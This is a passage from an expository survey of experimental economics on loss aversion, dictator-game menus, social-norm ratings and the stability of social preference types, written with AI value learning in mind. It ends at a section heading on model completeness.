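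In their first experiment, 500 participants recruited through a university laboratory in San Diego chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe at various rates of pay, some fixed and some dependent on chance. In the Kőszegi–Rabin model with η = 1, an even chance of 10 or 30 cents per line motivates a person with λ = 2 only as much as a fixed 15 cents, because she dislikes the risk of disappointment. It motivates a person with λ = 0.5 as much as a fixed 22.5 cents. The difference between someone's choices at fixed and uncertain rates therefore reveals her λ.

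The participants were then offered a 50 percent chance of earning 20 cents per line. Otherwise they would get a fixed sum however much they worked, usually 20 dollars in the "high" condition and usually nothing in the "low" one. Each extra line added 10 cents to expected pay in both conditions. But a loss-averse person does more lines in the high condition than in the low one, because earning only a few dollars from her work would be disappointing compared with the 20 she might have had. In the low condition, the more she works, the more she would miss out on if she got nothing.

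| λ | Value of an extra line, high condition | Value of an extra line, low condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (loss averse) | 14 cents | 6 cents |
| 1 (neutral) | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 0.5 (gain-seeking) | 8 cents | 12 cents |

Participants chose to do about 26 percent more work in the high condition, whereas effort should have been the same in both conditions if the reference point were the status quo or any other fixed amount. The increase was larger for people with a higher λ, although the correlation was only 0.18. Gain-seeking participants did slightly more on average in the high condition, when they should have done less.

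The second experiment, with 1,024 people in Bonn, concerned exchange. Participants first received one of two objects, such as a USB stick or a set of pens, and said how much they liked and wanted each. Campos-Mercade and colleagues treated an unusually strong liking for the assigned object as a sign of loss aversion. Participants then received one of two new objects and could keep it or swap it. In the high condition, there was a 50 percent chance that they would have to swap regardless of their choice. A loss-averse person should be more willing to swap in this condition, because if she tries to keep the object she risks losing it, whereas if she swaps she is certain to get the other one.

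On average, the chance of a forced swap had no effect on voluntary swapping. The rate was 38 percent in both the low condition, where nobody had to swap, and the high condition. But people with a higher λ were less likely to swap in the low condition and more likely to swap in the high condition. The estimated effect of the high condition was about −23 percentage points for someone with a λ of 0.5 and +10 points for someone with a λ of 2. The effect changed sign at a λ of about 1.5, whereas the theory predicts a change at 1.

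A fixed reference point cannot explain why the relationship reversed, so the exchange experiment is good evidence that expectations matter for some people. It is much less useful for predicting what any one person will do, because loss aversion and the experimental condition together explained only 2 percent of the variation in decisions to swap. The experiment also doesn't settle why earlier studies disagreed. Those studies may have had different mixtures of people or samples too small to detect a diluted effect, but nobody measured their participants' λ in this way. And in the work experiment, the average effect was large even before Campos-Mercade and colleagues separated people by λ.

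They accept that expectations probably don't fully determine the reference point. Habit, attention and what people already own may also shape it, and a value learner would have to estimate how much each contributes.

### How large is loss aversion?

Estimates of λ are more consistent than conclusions about reference points. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) covers 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. A person with this mean λ needs a possible gain of nearly 20 dollars to accept an even chance of losing 10. Few features of the studies were strongly related to the size of the estimates.

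Other averages are lower. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the result with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate and with two smaller meta-analyses, one by Neumann and Böckenholt on consumers' brand choices and one by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart on lotteries. The table adds the three averages from the 2026 experiments.

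| Source | Evidence | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | their own estimate | 2.25 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) | 33 studies of brand choice | 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) | 17 studies of lotteries | 1.31 |
| Brown and colleagues (2024) | 150 articles | 1.955 |
| Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2026) | transcription work | 1.65 |
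| Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2026) | exchange of objects | 1.49 |
| Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2026) | lotteries | 1.48 |

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. In prospect theory, λ is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people also value consumption itself, and this part of utility weighs losses and gains equally. With a fixed reference point and η = 1, a λ of 1.65 then means that a loss counts (1 + 1.65)/2, or about 1.33, times as much as an equal gain. A value learner that used a λ from one model in the other would get the strength of loss aversion wrong.

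Still, every average in the table is above 1, which makes the asymmetry between losses and gains one of the more dependable findings, at least for the groups researchers usually study. Individuals differ much more. About a quarter of the participants in both 2026 experiments appeared to be gain-seeking, though half of the individual estimates in the work experiment were too imprecise to tell which side of 1 they were on. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) found a similar share in earlier laboratory studies, but up to 59 percent in samples of the general population. An average from student experiments may therefore be on the wrong side of 1 for many of the people a deployed system would serve.

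A person's λ may not carry over from one kind of decision to another. Participants in the San Diego experiment also chose between lotteries, and their λ from the lotteries was almost unrelated to their λ from the work choices (a correlation of 0.09) and did not predict how they responded to the change in expectations. Other researchers have found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between loss aversion in risky choices and in exchange, so the true link may be stronger, but it is far from perfect.

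An error in the reference point can mislead a value learner more than an error in λ. Suppose an employee who earns 48,000 dollars expected a rise to 60,000 but gets 50,000. Measured from her expectation, she has lost 10,000 dollars, which prospect theory with a piecewise-linear value function values at −13,100 if λ is 1.31 and −22,500 if it is 2.25. Measured from her old salary, she has gained 2,000. A learner with a poor estimate of λ would misjudge how disappointed she is, but one that wrongly used her old salary as the reference point would conclude that she is pleased.

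## The dictator game with an option to take

In the reciprocity models, a person's choice depends on what another player could have done instead. Experiments with the dictator game, in which the other player has no move, suggest that it also depends on her own other options. None of the four families of models was built to represent this.

### One more option on the menu

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) had students at the University of Maryland play one of four versions of the game. In all of them, each player had 5 dollars and the dictator had another 5. In the baseline, dictators could give the other player up to 5 dollars. In the second version they could also take 1 dollar from the other player, and in the third they could take up to 5. The fourth version had the same options as the third, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail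 for a charity.

| Version | Dictators | Share who gave something | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 71% | gave $1.00 | gave $1.33 |
| Could take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0 | gave $0.33 |
| Could take $5 | 50 | 10% | took $4.50 | took $2.48 |
| Could take $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | $0 | took $1.00 |

Every option in the baseline was still available in the other versions, yet adding the option to take a single dollar halved the share of givers. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) report in their review of such experiments, *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, that only about 20 percent took the dollar. That leaves about 45 percent who neither gave nor took, compared with 29 percent in the baseline.

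Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, reports similar results from an experiment that came before List's. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two, and again the option to take made them less generous.

### Why a utility over payoffs cannot explain the switch

A dictator who gives 1 dollar in the baseline ends up with 9 dollars and the other player with 6, although she could have had 10 and left the other with 5. If her utility depends only on final payoffs, U(9, 6) must be greater than U(10, 5).

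The option to take a dollar adds the outcome (11, 4). If she likes it best, she takes the dollar. But she can't switch to giving nothing, because that would require U(10, 5) to be greater than U(9, 6). The argument holds for any fixed utility over payoffs, whether she cares about equality, the total or the worst-off person. Adding an option can therefore reduce the number of people who choose an old one, but can't increase it.

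Adding choice noise to the model does not explain the result, at least if one logit rule describes everybody, because under such a rule a new option leaves the relative odds of the old ones unchanged. If 20 percent of dictators take the dollar, the other 80 percent should divide as they did in the baseline, so 57 percent of all dictators should give something and 23 percent should give nothing. The actual shares were 35 and about 45 percent.

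List's experiment alone is weaker evidence than this argument may suggest. Only 24 people played the baseline, so the rise in the share who neither gave nor took could be chance. The fall in giving is statistically significant, but some peculiar utility functions would allow it, such as one that ranks taking a dollar above giving one, and giving one above doing nothing. Inequity aversion does not allow it, because Fehr–Schmidt dictators either equalise payoffs or keep as much as they can. A taking option should therefore turn the keepers into takers without changing what the givers do. Similar results from Bardsley, and from a 2013 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, make chance a less likely explanation.

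The last two versions are another test because they had the same possible final payoffs. The median dictator took $4.50 when the money was a gift from the experimenter and nothing when the players had earned it. A model could include a person's idea of what each player deserves, as Cappelen and colleagues did in 2007. But in their model the fair division of unearned money is always an equal split, so it cannot explain why the option to take reduces giving in the second version.

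List suggests that people infer from the menu which social norm applies. In the baseline, giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do. Once she can take money, keeping just her extra 5 dollars shows some restraint. Bardsley is more sceptical and thinks the results suggest that giving in dictator games may be an artefact of the experiment. An experimenter who hands someone money and asks how much she wants to give away is hinting that she should give some.

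Both explanations say that people take cues from the menu about how to act, so these data can hardly distinguish between them. The difference still matters for value learning, because norms that produced the gifts may also affect choices outside the laboratory, whereas a wish to please the experimenter would not. Pure selfishness doesn't fit the data, since many dictators took less than they could have, even when the money was unearned.

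### Choosing not to know

People also behave less generously when they can avoid finding out what their choices do to others. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had dictators choose between option A, which paid them 6 dollars, and option B, which paid them 5. There were two possibilities for the other player:

| | A pays the other player | B pays the other player |
|---|---|---|
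| Interests conflict | $1 | $5 |
| Interests agree | $5 | $1 |

Dictators did not know which possibility was real, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 percent chose without clicking. Dictators were also significantly less generous than those in a separate treatment who knew from the start that their interests conflicted with the other player's.

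A stable concern for the other player's payoff would not produce this. Suppose a dictator values her own money plus *w* times the other player's. If she knows that their interests conflict, B is worth 5 + 5*w* and A is worth 6 + *w*, so she chooses B when *w* is above 0.25. Now suppose their interests are equally likely to conflict or agree. If she clicks to find out which, she can choose B when they conflict and A when they agree, which is worth 5.5 + 5*w* on average. Choosing A without clicking is worth 6 + 3*w* on average. Clicking is therefore better when *w* is above 0.25, the same threshold as before, so everyone who would make the fair choice with full information should click.

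*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. Across 14 studies of the game, Grossman and Hua count 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 percent) who avoided the information, with rates in individual studies ranging from 16 to 73 percent. In one experiment, the rate fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when the information appeared by default. Some participants may simply not have paid attention. We therefore can't reliably infer from a failure to click that someone is looking for an excuse, or from a selfish choice made without clicking that she doesn't care.

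### Adding a rating for appropriateness

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, kept the utility function but added a measured social norm:

*u*(*a*) = V(π(*a*)) + γ × N(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the money a person gets from action *a*, and V is how much she values it. N(*a*) is how appropriate people in her society jointly consider the action, on a scale from −1 to 1, and γ is how much she cares about appropriateness. N resembles Akerlof and Kranton's prescriptions, except that Krupka and Weber measured it before using it to explain behaviour.

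They asked 199 people, most in Pittsburgh and the rest at the University of Michigan, to read descriptions of dictator games and rate every possible action on a four-point scale. The raters did not play the games. Each rater earned a bonus of 5 or 10 dollars if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session, so they had an incentive to report what they thought others would say instead of their own opinion.

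The first test compared two games with the same possible final payoffs. In the standard game, the dictator started with 10 dollars and the other player with nothing. In the "bully" game, both started with 5 dollars and the dictator could give or take up to 5. A split of 8 dollars for the dictator and 2 for the other player had an average rating of −0.44 when the dictator gave 2 dollars and −0.67 when the dictator took 3. The equal split had a high rating in both games. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more people would choose the equal split in the bully game, and that more of the remaining dictators would end up with all 10 dollars.

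Krupka and Weber tested these predictions on 106 other students. Leaving out the few who gave away more than half, 37 percent chose the equal split in the bully game and 17 percent in the standard game. Of those who kept more than half, 52 percent kept everything in the bully game and 40 percent in the standard game. They report that both differences were statistically significant, but the second is less secure because only 16 people in each game kept everything. Capraro and colleagues also point out that several other experiments did not find more generosity in games that start with money in the recipient's hands.

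Krupka and Weber then collected ratings for List's games. Giving nothing had an average rating of −0.75 in the baseline but −0.26 when dictators could have taken a dollar. Ratings for giving half or more hardly changed. To predict choices from the ratings, they used the logit rule with the weights they had estimated from their own experiment, 0.656 per dollar and 1.858 for γ. With these weights, the 0.49 rise in the rating is worth as much to a dictator who gives nothing as an extra 1.39 dollars. It makes giving nothing about two and a half times as likely, relative to an equal split, as in the baseline.

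The predicted changes were generally in the direction that List had found, although Krupka and Weber had not used List's data to set the weights. The same approach predicted that many people would avoid information in the hidden-payoff game and that fair choices would become less common there. It also fitted an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which many dictators opted out, keeping their 10 dollars without the other player ever learning about the game. Raters scored opting out at −0.07 and keeping all the money in the standard game at −0.80, although the payoffs were the same.

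The predictions were less accurate in size. Weights estimated from 10-dollar games generally predicted too much fair behaviour in 5-dollar games. The estimates imply that dictators in Krupka and Weber's experiment would give up 5.66 dollars to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate, while those in List's experiment would give up only 2.67 dollars. Krupka and Weber describe the weights as fairly constant because they found no statistically significant differences between experiments when they estimated each weight separately. But their data from List included only 70 dictators, too few for a sensitive test.

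Both amounts are a little over half of the money at stake, so people may be willing to give up a fixed share of the stakes to behave appropriately. Two experiments are too few to establish such a rule. If the rule holds, a value learner would have to rescale the weights whenever the stakes changed, as economists must do with the reciprocity weight in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model.

### Does each new situation need a new survey?

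Krupka and Weber's method can make predictions in advance, because the ratings come from people who have not played the game. This partly answers Fehr and Schmidt's objection that appeals to social norms can fit almost any result. But each new menu requires new ratings, because the formula does not imply that an option to take a dollar will raise the rating of giving nothing from −0.75 to −0.26.

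The choice of raters within a population seems to matter little. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, obtained similar ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. The choice of population matters more. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, used the method to study norms about tipping and punctuality, and found that foreign-born students rated the same behaviour differently depending on whether they were trying to match the ratings of American students or of people from their home country.

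A shared rating can also be wrong for an individual. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan choosing between a 5-dollar steak and a 10-dollar vegan meal. She may buy the vegan meal even if she believes that most people consider the steak more appropriate. Capraro and Perc proposed replacing the shared rating with the person's own judgment of what is right, but a value learner would then need ratings from every user.

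Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tried to avoid surveys by calculating the norm from the payoffs. In their model, a player's regret is the difference between what she could have got and what she did get, and an outcome is more appropriate when the players' total regret is lower. This gives predictions for new menus without new ratings. Capraro and colleagues object that the model always ranks an outcome that is better for everyone as more appropriate, so it cannot explain why some people refuse to tell a lie that would benefit both sides. If the norm depends only on final payoffs, it must also be the same in the standard and bully games, but Krupka and Weber's raters judged those games differently.

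### Utility over descriptions

Wording can change choices even when the menu and the payoffs stay the same. In one experiment that Capraro and colleagues review, people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street game". In another, responders in the ultimatum game turned down low offers more often when doing so was labelled "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was labelled "reducing the proposer's payoff".

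Capraro and colleagues therefore propose that utility should depend on how people describe actions, so that two descriptions of the same outcome can have different utilities. In their view, this generalises models like Krupka and Weber's, since the utility of a description can include its moral value. The proposal also covers some effects of reference points. For example, credit card companies wanted shops to advertise a discount for cash rather than a surcharge for cards, although customers would pay the same prices.

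This approach can accommodate all of the results in this section, but only because it places so few restrictions on utility. To predict what people will do under a new description, a modeller needs to know its utility. "Give nothing" also describes the same action in List's baseline and in the version with an option to take, so the description would have to mention the other options too, and someone would have to decide how much of the menu to include.

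A language model might be able to score descriptions without a survey. Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues tested this idea in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), using 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 articles. They asked GPT-4 to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how positively people in the relevant country would rate keeping everything, giving half and giving everything. Dictators were more generous when the gap between the scores for giving and keeping was larger. The pooled effect was 0.08 (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.13).

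This shows that the scores contain some information about behaviour, but it did not test whether they could predict choices in advance. Capraro and colleagues fitted a separate line to the choices in each article and averaged the slopes. They have not yet proposed a specific utility function. The scores also missed one of the wording effects that motivated the work. In an experiment by Capraro and Vanzo, people were less altruistic when the generous action was called "boost" than when it was called "donate". GPT-4 gave both versions the same scores, 3.25 for keeping the money and 5.75 for giving it away, so a model based on those scores would have predicted no difference.

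## Predicting the same people in different games

A model can match a population's overall behaviour without accurately describing any individual in it. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 mix of types roughly fitted behaviour in several games, but different people had played each game. To test the model on individuals, experimenters must have the same people play several games, then use each person's choices in some games to predict their choices in the others.

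### Sixty-one students and four games

In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) had 72 students at Royal Holloway, none of them economists, play four two-player games. Each student made decisions in every role and learned what the others had done only at the end, when a random draw decided which game would count for payment.

Two of the games measured each student's weights. As ultimatum responders, students accepted or rejected every whole-pound offer out of 20 pounds, and the lowest offer a student accepted determined her envy weight α. The ordinary dictator game can't measure the guilt weight β precisely, so Blanco and colleagues changed it. Dictators made 21 choices between keeping 20 pounds, with nothing for the other player, and an equal division that ranged from nothing to 20 pounds each. A dictator who is indifferent between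 keeping the 20 pounds and an equal division of *x* pounds each has β = 1 − *x*/20. If she starts to prefer the equal division at about 8 pounds each, her β is about 0.6. Eleven students switched back and forth in one of the two tasks, so their weights were unclear, which left 61 students.

The envy weights had almost the same distribution as in the 1999 mix. The guilt weights were higher, with 56 percent of students at 0.5 or above, compared with 40 percent in 1999. Envy and guilt were uncorrelated (−0.03), and 23 of the 61 students had more guilt than envy, though Fehr and Schmidt had assumed nobody would.

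Blanco and colleagues then used the weights to predict four other decisions. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 14 pounds each, mutual defection paid 10 each, and a lone defector got 17 while the cooperator got 7. In the public-good game, each player had 10 pounds, and every pound contributed returned 0.70 pounds to each player.

| Decision | Weight that implies it | Students with that weight | Students who made the decision | Among students with the weight | Among the others |
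|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Defect after the first mover cooperates | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

(The first row leaves out two students who offered more than half. The last assumes that first movers correctly guess how many second movers have enough guilt to cooperate.)

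In three of the four rows, the number of students who made the decision did not differ significantly from the number with the relevant weight. But the model predicted individual students' decisions little better than chance. In the public-good game, for example, 20 students had too little guilt to contribute and 17 contributed nothing, but only 7 students were in both groups. Picking 20 students at random would have caught between 5 and 6 of the 17.

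Second movers showed the opposite pattern. Nearly twice as many defected as the model implied, but 80 percent of students with low guilt weights defected, compared with 54 percent of those with higher weights. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the correlation between guilt weight and cooperation was clearer (0.34, p = 0.007).

An economist with only the pooled data would have missed all this. When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single pair of weights to everyone's choices, they got an α of 0.91 and a β of 0.38, both clearly above zero and close to the averages in the 1999 mix.

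The students' choices were correlated across games. Those who repaid cooperation as second movers also made higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49), contributed more to the public good (0.41) and cooperated more often as first movers (0.43). Nine students offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half of their money, while eleven did none of these things. Inequity aversion doesn't easily explain the nine cooperators. A first mover who cooperates risks ending up 10 pounds behind, so people who take that risk should have little envy, yet the cooperators' envy weights were, if anything, above average. Blanco and colleagues suggest that such people follow a norm of cooperating and demanding the same from others. Cooperative people may also expect more cooperation because they judge others by themselves.

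Their general explanation is that a single formula captures different motives in different games, and that having one of these motives does not predict having another. A responder who rejects a low offer may want to punish the proposer, whereas a dictator has nobody to punish. They would therefore expect weights from one game to predict choices only in games where the same motives dominate, and they warn that it is hard to know in advance which games those are.

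### Three types of student in Zurich

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) predicted individuals' choices much more successfully. They had 174 students in Zurich each make 117 choices between two divisions of money, and repeat them three months later. In 39 of the choices, the other player had no move. In the remaining 78, the other player had first given up a fixed division, a move that either helped or hurt the student.

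Bruhin and colleagues' model keeps Charness and Rabin's three weights, for being ahead, being behind and having been treated badly, and adds a fourth for having been treated kindly. They fitted these weights once for everybody together, once for each student separately, and once with a finite mixture model. A mixture model represents the population as a few types and estimates each type's weights and the probability that each person belongs to each type. The researchers chose the number of types but not their weights. Three types gave the clearest sorting of the 160 students whose choices were consistent enough to analyse.

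| Type | Share of students | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | pays 86 cents to give the other player a dollar | pays 19 cents to give a dollar |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | pays 15 cents to give a dollar | pays 7 cents to give a dollar |
| Envious | about 10% | no significant concern | pays 78 cents to take a dollar away |

Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type. They think earlier experiments probably led researchers to count moderate altruists as selfish because those experiments offered few cheap ways to help.

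Three months later, 76 percent of the students were still classified as the same type. The envious type was the least stable, and only 57 percent of the students classified as envious at the second session had also been envious at the first.

In the second session, the students also played ten trust games as second movers. The first mover could settle for 600 points each or trust the second mover, who then chose between keeping 1,200 points and returning the trust by giving up some of them so that the first mover got 900. The cost of returning trust ranged from 0 to 900 points. A moderate altruist who pays at most 15 cents to give someone a dollar should pay at most 135 points to give someone 900, so she should return trust when it costs 100 points but not when it costs 200. In two further games, the other player first chose a fair or a selfish division, and the student could then pay up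 to 30 points to raise or lower that player's payoff by ten times as much.

| Information used to predict choices | Variance explained, trust games | Variance explained, reward and punishment games |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, cognitive skills and demographics | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| The same, plus predictions from the student's type | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| The same, plus the student's own estimated weights | 37.4% | 30.2% |

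The three-type model has 12 preference weights, four for each type, while separate estimates for 160 students require 640. The extra weights added little, and predictions did not improve at all when Bruhin and colleagues used individual estimates in place of the types. They suspect that individual estimates partly fit noise, which averages out within a type. The type model still needs data on each person, since the researchers used all 117 of a student's choices to assign her to a type.

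The largest errors involved reciprocity. The envious type puts no significant weight on a poorer player's payoff, so the model predicted that these students would return trust only by mistake. When the cost was low or moderate, however, they returned it about as often as the moderate altruists. The model also predicted that the two altruistic types would never punish, but they paid to punish a first mover who took 900 points and left them 300 when 600 each was available. Bruhin and colleagues conjecture that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in these games than in the 117 choices, and that a better model would need a separate measure of how kind each action seems. The weight on kind acts also changed the most between sessions.

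### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the difference comes from the amount of data. Each of Blanco and colleagues' weights depended on a single switching point, and each person made the decisions to be predicted only once. Random error in two measurements pulls the correlation between them towards zero. If half of the variation in each measurement is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will look like 0.3. With 61 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant. The measured correlation between guilt and public-good contributions was 0.13, but a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

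But noise can't be the whole explanation, because some of the same one-off decisions were strongly correlated with each other. A student's single choice as second mover predicted her ultimatum offer and her contribution much better than her guilt weight did.

The similarity of the games probably matters more. In Zurich, every choice that Bruhin and colleagues predicted had the same structure as the choices they had used for fitting: the other player had already moved, and the student picked from a list of known outcomes. Blanco and colleagues took weights from choices of this kind and used them to predict offers, contributions and first moves, whose outcomes depend on what the other player does. As in Zurich, their one success with individuals was in predicting a choice between known outcomes. This was the second move in the prisoner's dilemma, where a student chooses between 14 pounds each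 and 17 for themselves with 7 for the other player, much as in a dictator game.

Differences in what students expected of each other cannot explain all of the model's failures. Some of its predictions do not depend on those expectations, namely those for students with a β above 0.5 when they play the ultimatum game and for students with a β below 0.3 when they play the public-good game. Many of these students did not act as predicted, so they must have made mistakes or had motives that the dictator task did not measure.

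The researchers also measured success differently. A student's age and personality are the same in all ten trust games, so they cannot explain why she returns trust when it costs 100 points and keeps the money when it costs 800. The model's predictions do change with the cost. Some of the jump from 5.9 to 34.9 percent therefore comes from people giving less when giving is expensive, which a model could predict without any information about the individual.

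Yang, Onderstal and Schram (2016), in *Inequity aversion revisited*, tested the role of reciprocity. They found stronger evidence than earlier studies that the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts individual choices, and the result held when they changed the stakes. But the model predicted much less well when people could respond to each other's actions. They concluded that estimates from games with reciprocity probably exaggerate inequity aversion, especially envy. This criticism applies to the envy weights of Blanco and colleagues, which they estimated from responders' choices in the ultimatum game.

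*Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time* (Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2019) reviews other within-person tests and reports mixed results. Teyssier measured inequity aversion by the same method as Blanco and colleagues, and found that it explained contributions to a public good when players moved in turn but not when they moved at the same time. Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who rejected low ultimatum offers did not behave differently in other games from those who accepted them. But Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found correlations across five games and described a "cooperative phenotype".

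### Preference types outside the student laboratory

Hedegaard and colleagues ran their own test online with a varied sample of Danish adults. Participants made 14 choices between 50 kroner for each player and an unequal division. The unequal division put the participant ahead in half of the choices and behind in the other half. The points at which she switched between the equal and unequal divisions gave her weights when ahead and when behind. About 27 percent of the 885 people who made these choices were inconsistent, compared with about 5 percent in an earlier student experiment. The main analysis excludes them and covers the remaining 650.

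The weights predicted both how much people contributed to a public good and whether they returned trust. People who cared about a poorer player's payoff contributed about 5 kroner more out of 50, and were 14 percentage points more likely to return trust. The weights were better predictors than any of 21 other variables, including income, education, personality, intelligence scores and political attitudes. Still, they explained only about 6 percent of the variation in contributions and 3 or 4 percent in returning trust.

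These figures look poor compared with those from Zurich, but each Dane made only one decision in each game, so none of the explained variation came from changes in cost. The public-good figure may overstate how much preferences explain, because the prediction also used what each person expected others to contribute. Preference types without these expectations explained only 2 or 3 percent. The public-good game took place more than a year before the 14 choices, so its result is some evidence that preferences are stable. The trust game was in the same wave of experiments as the choices, so its result can't provide such evidence.

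Hedegaard and colleagues also tested the standard dictator game as a predictor. The amount a person kept did not significantly predict her contribution, whether she returned trust, or even her weights in the 14 choices. This fits the evidence from List and Bardsley that dictators take cues from the options they are offered, and it makes the dictator game, the simplest measure of generosity, a poor basis for a value learner.

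A much larger study found clearer types. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, had 1,731 people, broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland, choose among seven divisions of money in each of 12 tasks. In some tasks they could pay to help another person, and in others they could pay to leave that person with less. An algorithm grouped people who made similar choices, without assuming any utility function. It found the same three groups in each of four datasets: inequality-averse people, altruists and people who mostly maximised their own payoff. Allowing four or five groups revealed no important new type, while allowing only two combined people with incompatible motives.

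The researchers surveyed 467 of these people in both 2017 and 2020. The inequality-averse share fell from 48 to 45 percent and the altruistic share from 42 to 39 percent, while the selfish share rose from 10 to 16 percent. These shares could stay fairly steady even if individuals swapped types, so they are weaker evidence of stability than the 76 percent in Zurich.

Fehr and colleagues fitted weights to people's choices in the 12 tasks, then used them to predict choices in new tasks where every division left the same person ahead. An inequality-averse person who had always chosen the equal division could not repeat that choice, because every option was now unequal. Depending on the dataset, predictions from the three types matched people's exact choices 66.5 to 72.5 percent of the time, and predictions from individual weights matched them 67.9 to 70.4 percent of the time. A random guess among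 the seven options would be right 14 percent of the time. This result is impressive, but the new tasks still involved dividing money with a passive stranger, so it does not contradict what Blanco and colleagues found across games.

The studies disagree about which types exist:

| Sample | Inequality averse | Altruistic | Selfish | Other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich students (Bruhin and colleagues) | none | about 90% | none | about 10% envious |
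| Danish adults (Hedegaard and colleagues) | 23% | 32% | 20% | 14% maximin, 11% others |
| Swiss adults (Fehr and colleagues) | 45–54% | 30–42% | 10–24% | none |

In a German sample of 3,500 people, Kerschbamer and Müller classified about two thirds as inequality averse. Some of these differences may be real, since Bellemare and colleagues had already found that in the Netherlands, young, educated people care less about equality than other adults do.

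The options differed too. The Zurich students were never offered an equal division, while the Swiss adults were offered one in all 12 tasks that determined their type. Bruhin and colleagues cite an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller that shows how much the availability of an equal split can affect choices. When proposers in a small ultimatum game could choose between 10 each and 17 for themselves with 3 for the responder, 71 percent chose the equal split. When the experimenters replaced the equal split with 9 for the proposer and 11 for the responder, only 33 percent chose that option over the 17-3 split. If a learner used the type shares from one of these studies, its estimates would also reflect the options that study offered.

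### From the laboratory to the field

In 2007, the economists Steven Levitt and John List questioned whether social preferences measured in laboratories reveal much about behaviour elsewhere. They split utility into a part that depends on wealth and a moral part that depends on the harm an action does to others, the social norms against it and how closely other people are watching. Laboratory participants know a researcher is recording their choices, and the stakes are usually small, so the moral part may count for more than it would in a market. People also choose which markets to enter, but an experimenter assigns them to a game. List had found that sports-card dealers repaid generous offers with better cards when they knew they were in an experiment, but did this far less in ordinary trading.

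The economist Colin Camerer replied that close scrutiny and low stakes are features of particular experiments, and that experimenters can change them. He also argued that many experiments are meant to test a general theory, not to forecast behaviour in a specific market. When he reviewed studies whose laboratory and field settings were closely matched, he found no replicated evidence that laboratory results failed to carry over. This is a reasonable defence of experiments as a method, but it gives little support for using an abstract game to measure a person's generosity and then predict how she will treat her colleagues, because those settings are not closely matched.

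Bruhin and colleagues cite studies that found links between individuals' choices in the laboratory and in the field, on trust, charitable giving and contributions to public goods. In Karlan's study of borrowers in Peru, for instance, people who returned more money in a trust game were more likely to repay their loans.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, had the same participants play a variety of games, observed several of their social behaviours in the field and asked them about similar behaviour in the past. The games explained both the observed and the reported behaviour poorly. Comparing many games with many behaviours in one sample leaves less room for reporting only the pairs that happen to match, so this result deserves more weight than a single positive correlation. It doesn't prove that people lack stable social preferences,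 because one choice in a game and one act of helping are both noisy measurements.

The 2025 published version of Fehr and Charness's review is more optimistic. It concludes that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. It also finds that laboratory and field evidence increasingly agree on several points, including the effect of unequal wages on morale, employees' resistance to wage cuts, and the role of social preferences in collective action and the politics of redistribution.

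Most of these conclusions concern how people respond on average, so they are compatible with the results of Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez. An employer could correctly predict that a wage cut will damage morale and still be unable to tell, from how employees play a dictator game, which of them will work less hard.

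## Economic models against flexible predictors in new domains

Bruhin and colleagues' preference types, together with students' background data, explained about 35 percent of the variation in trust-game choices in Zurich. That figure isn't enough to judge the model. If the remaining variation is random, no model could do better, but if it follows a pattern, the model has missed something. A model can also fit well merely because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Economists now have separate measures for these two problems, and a third for how well a fitted model predicts in a new setting.

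### Completeness, restrictiveness and transfer error

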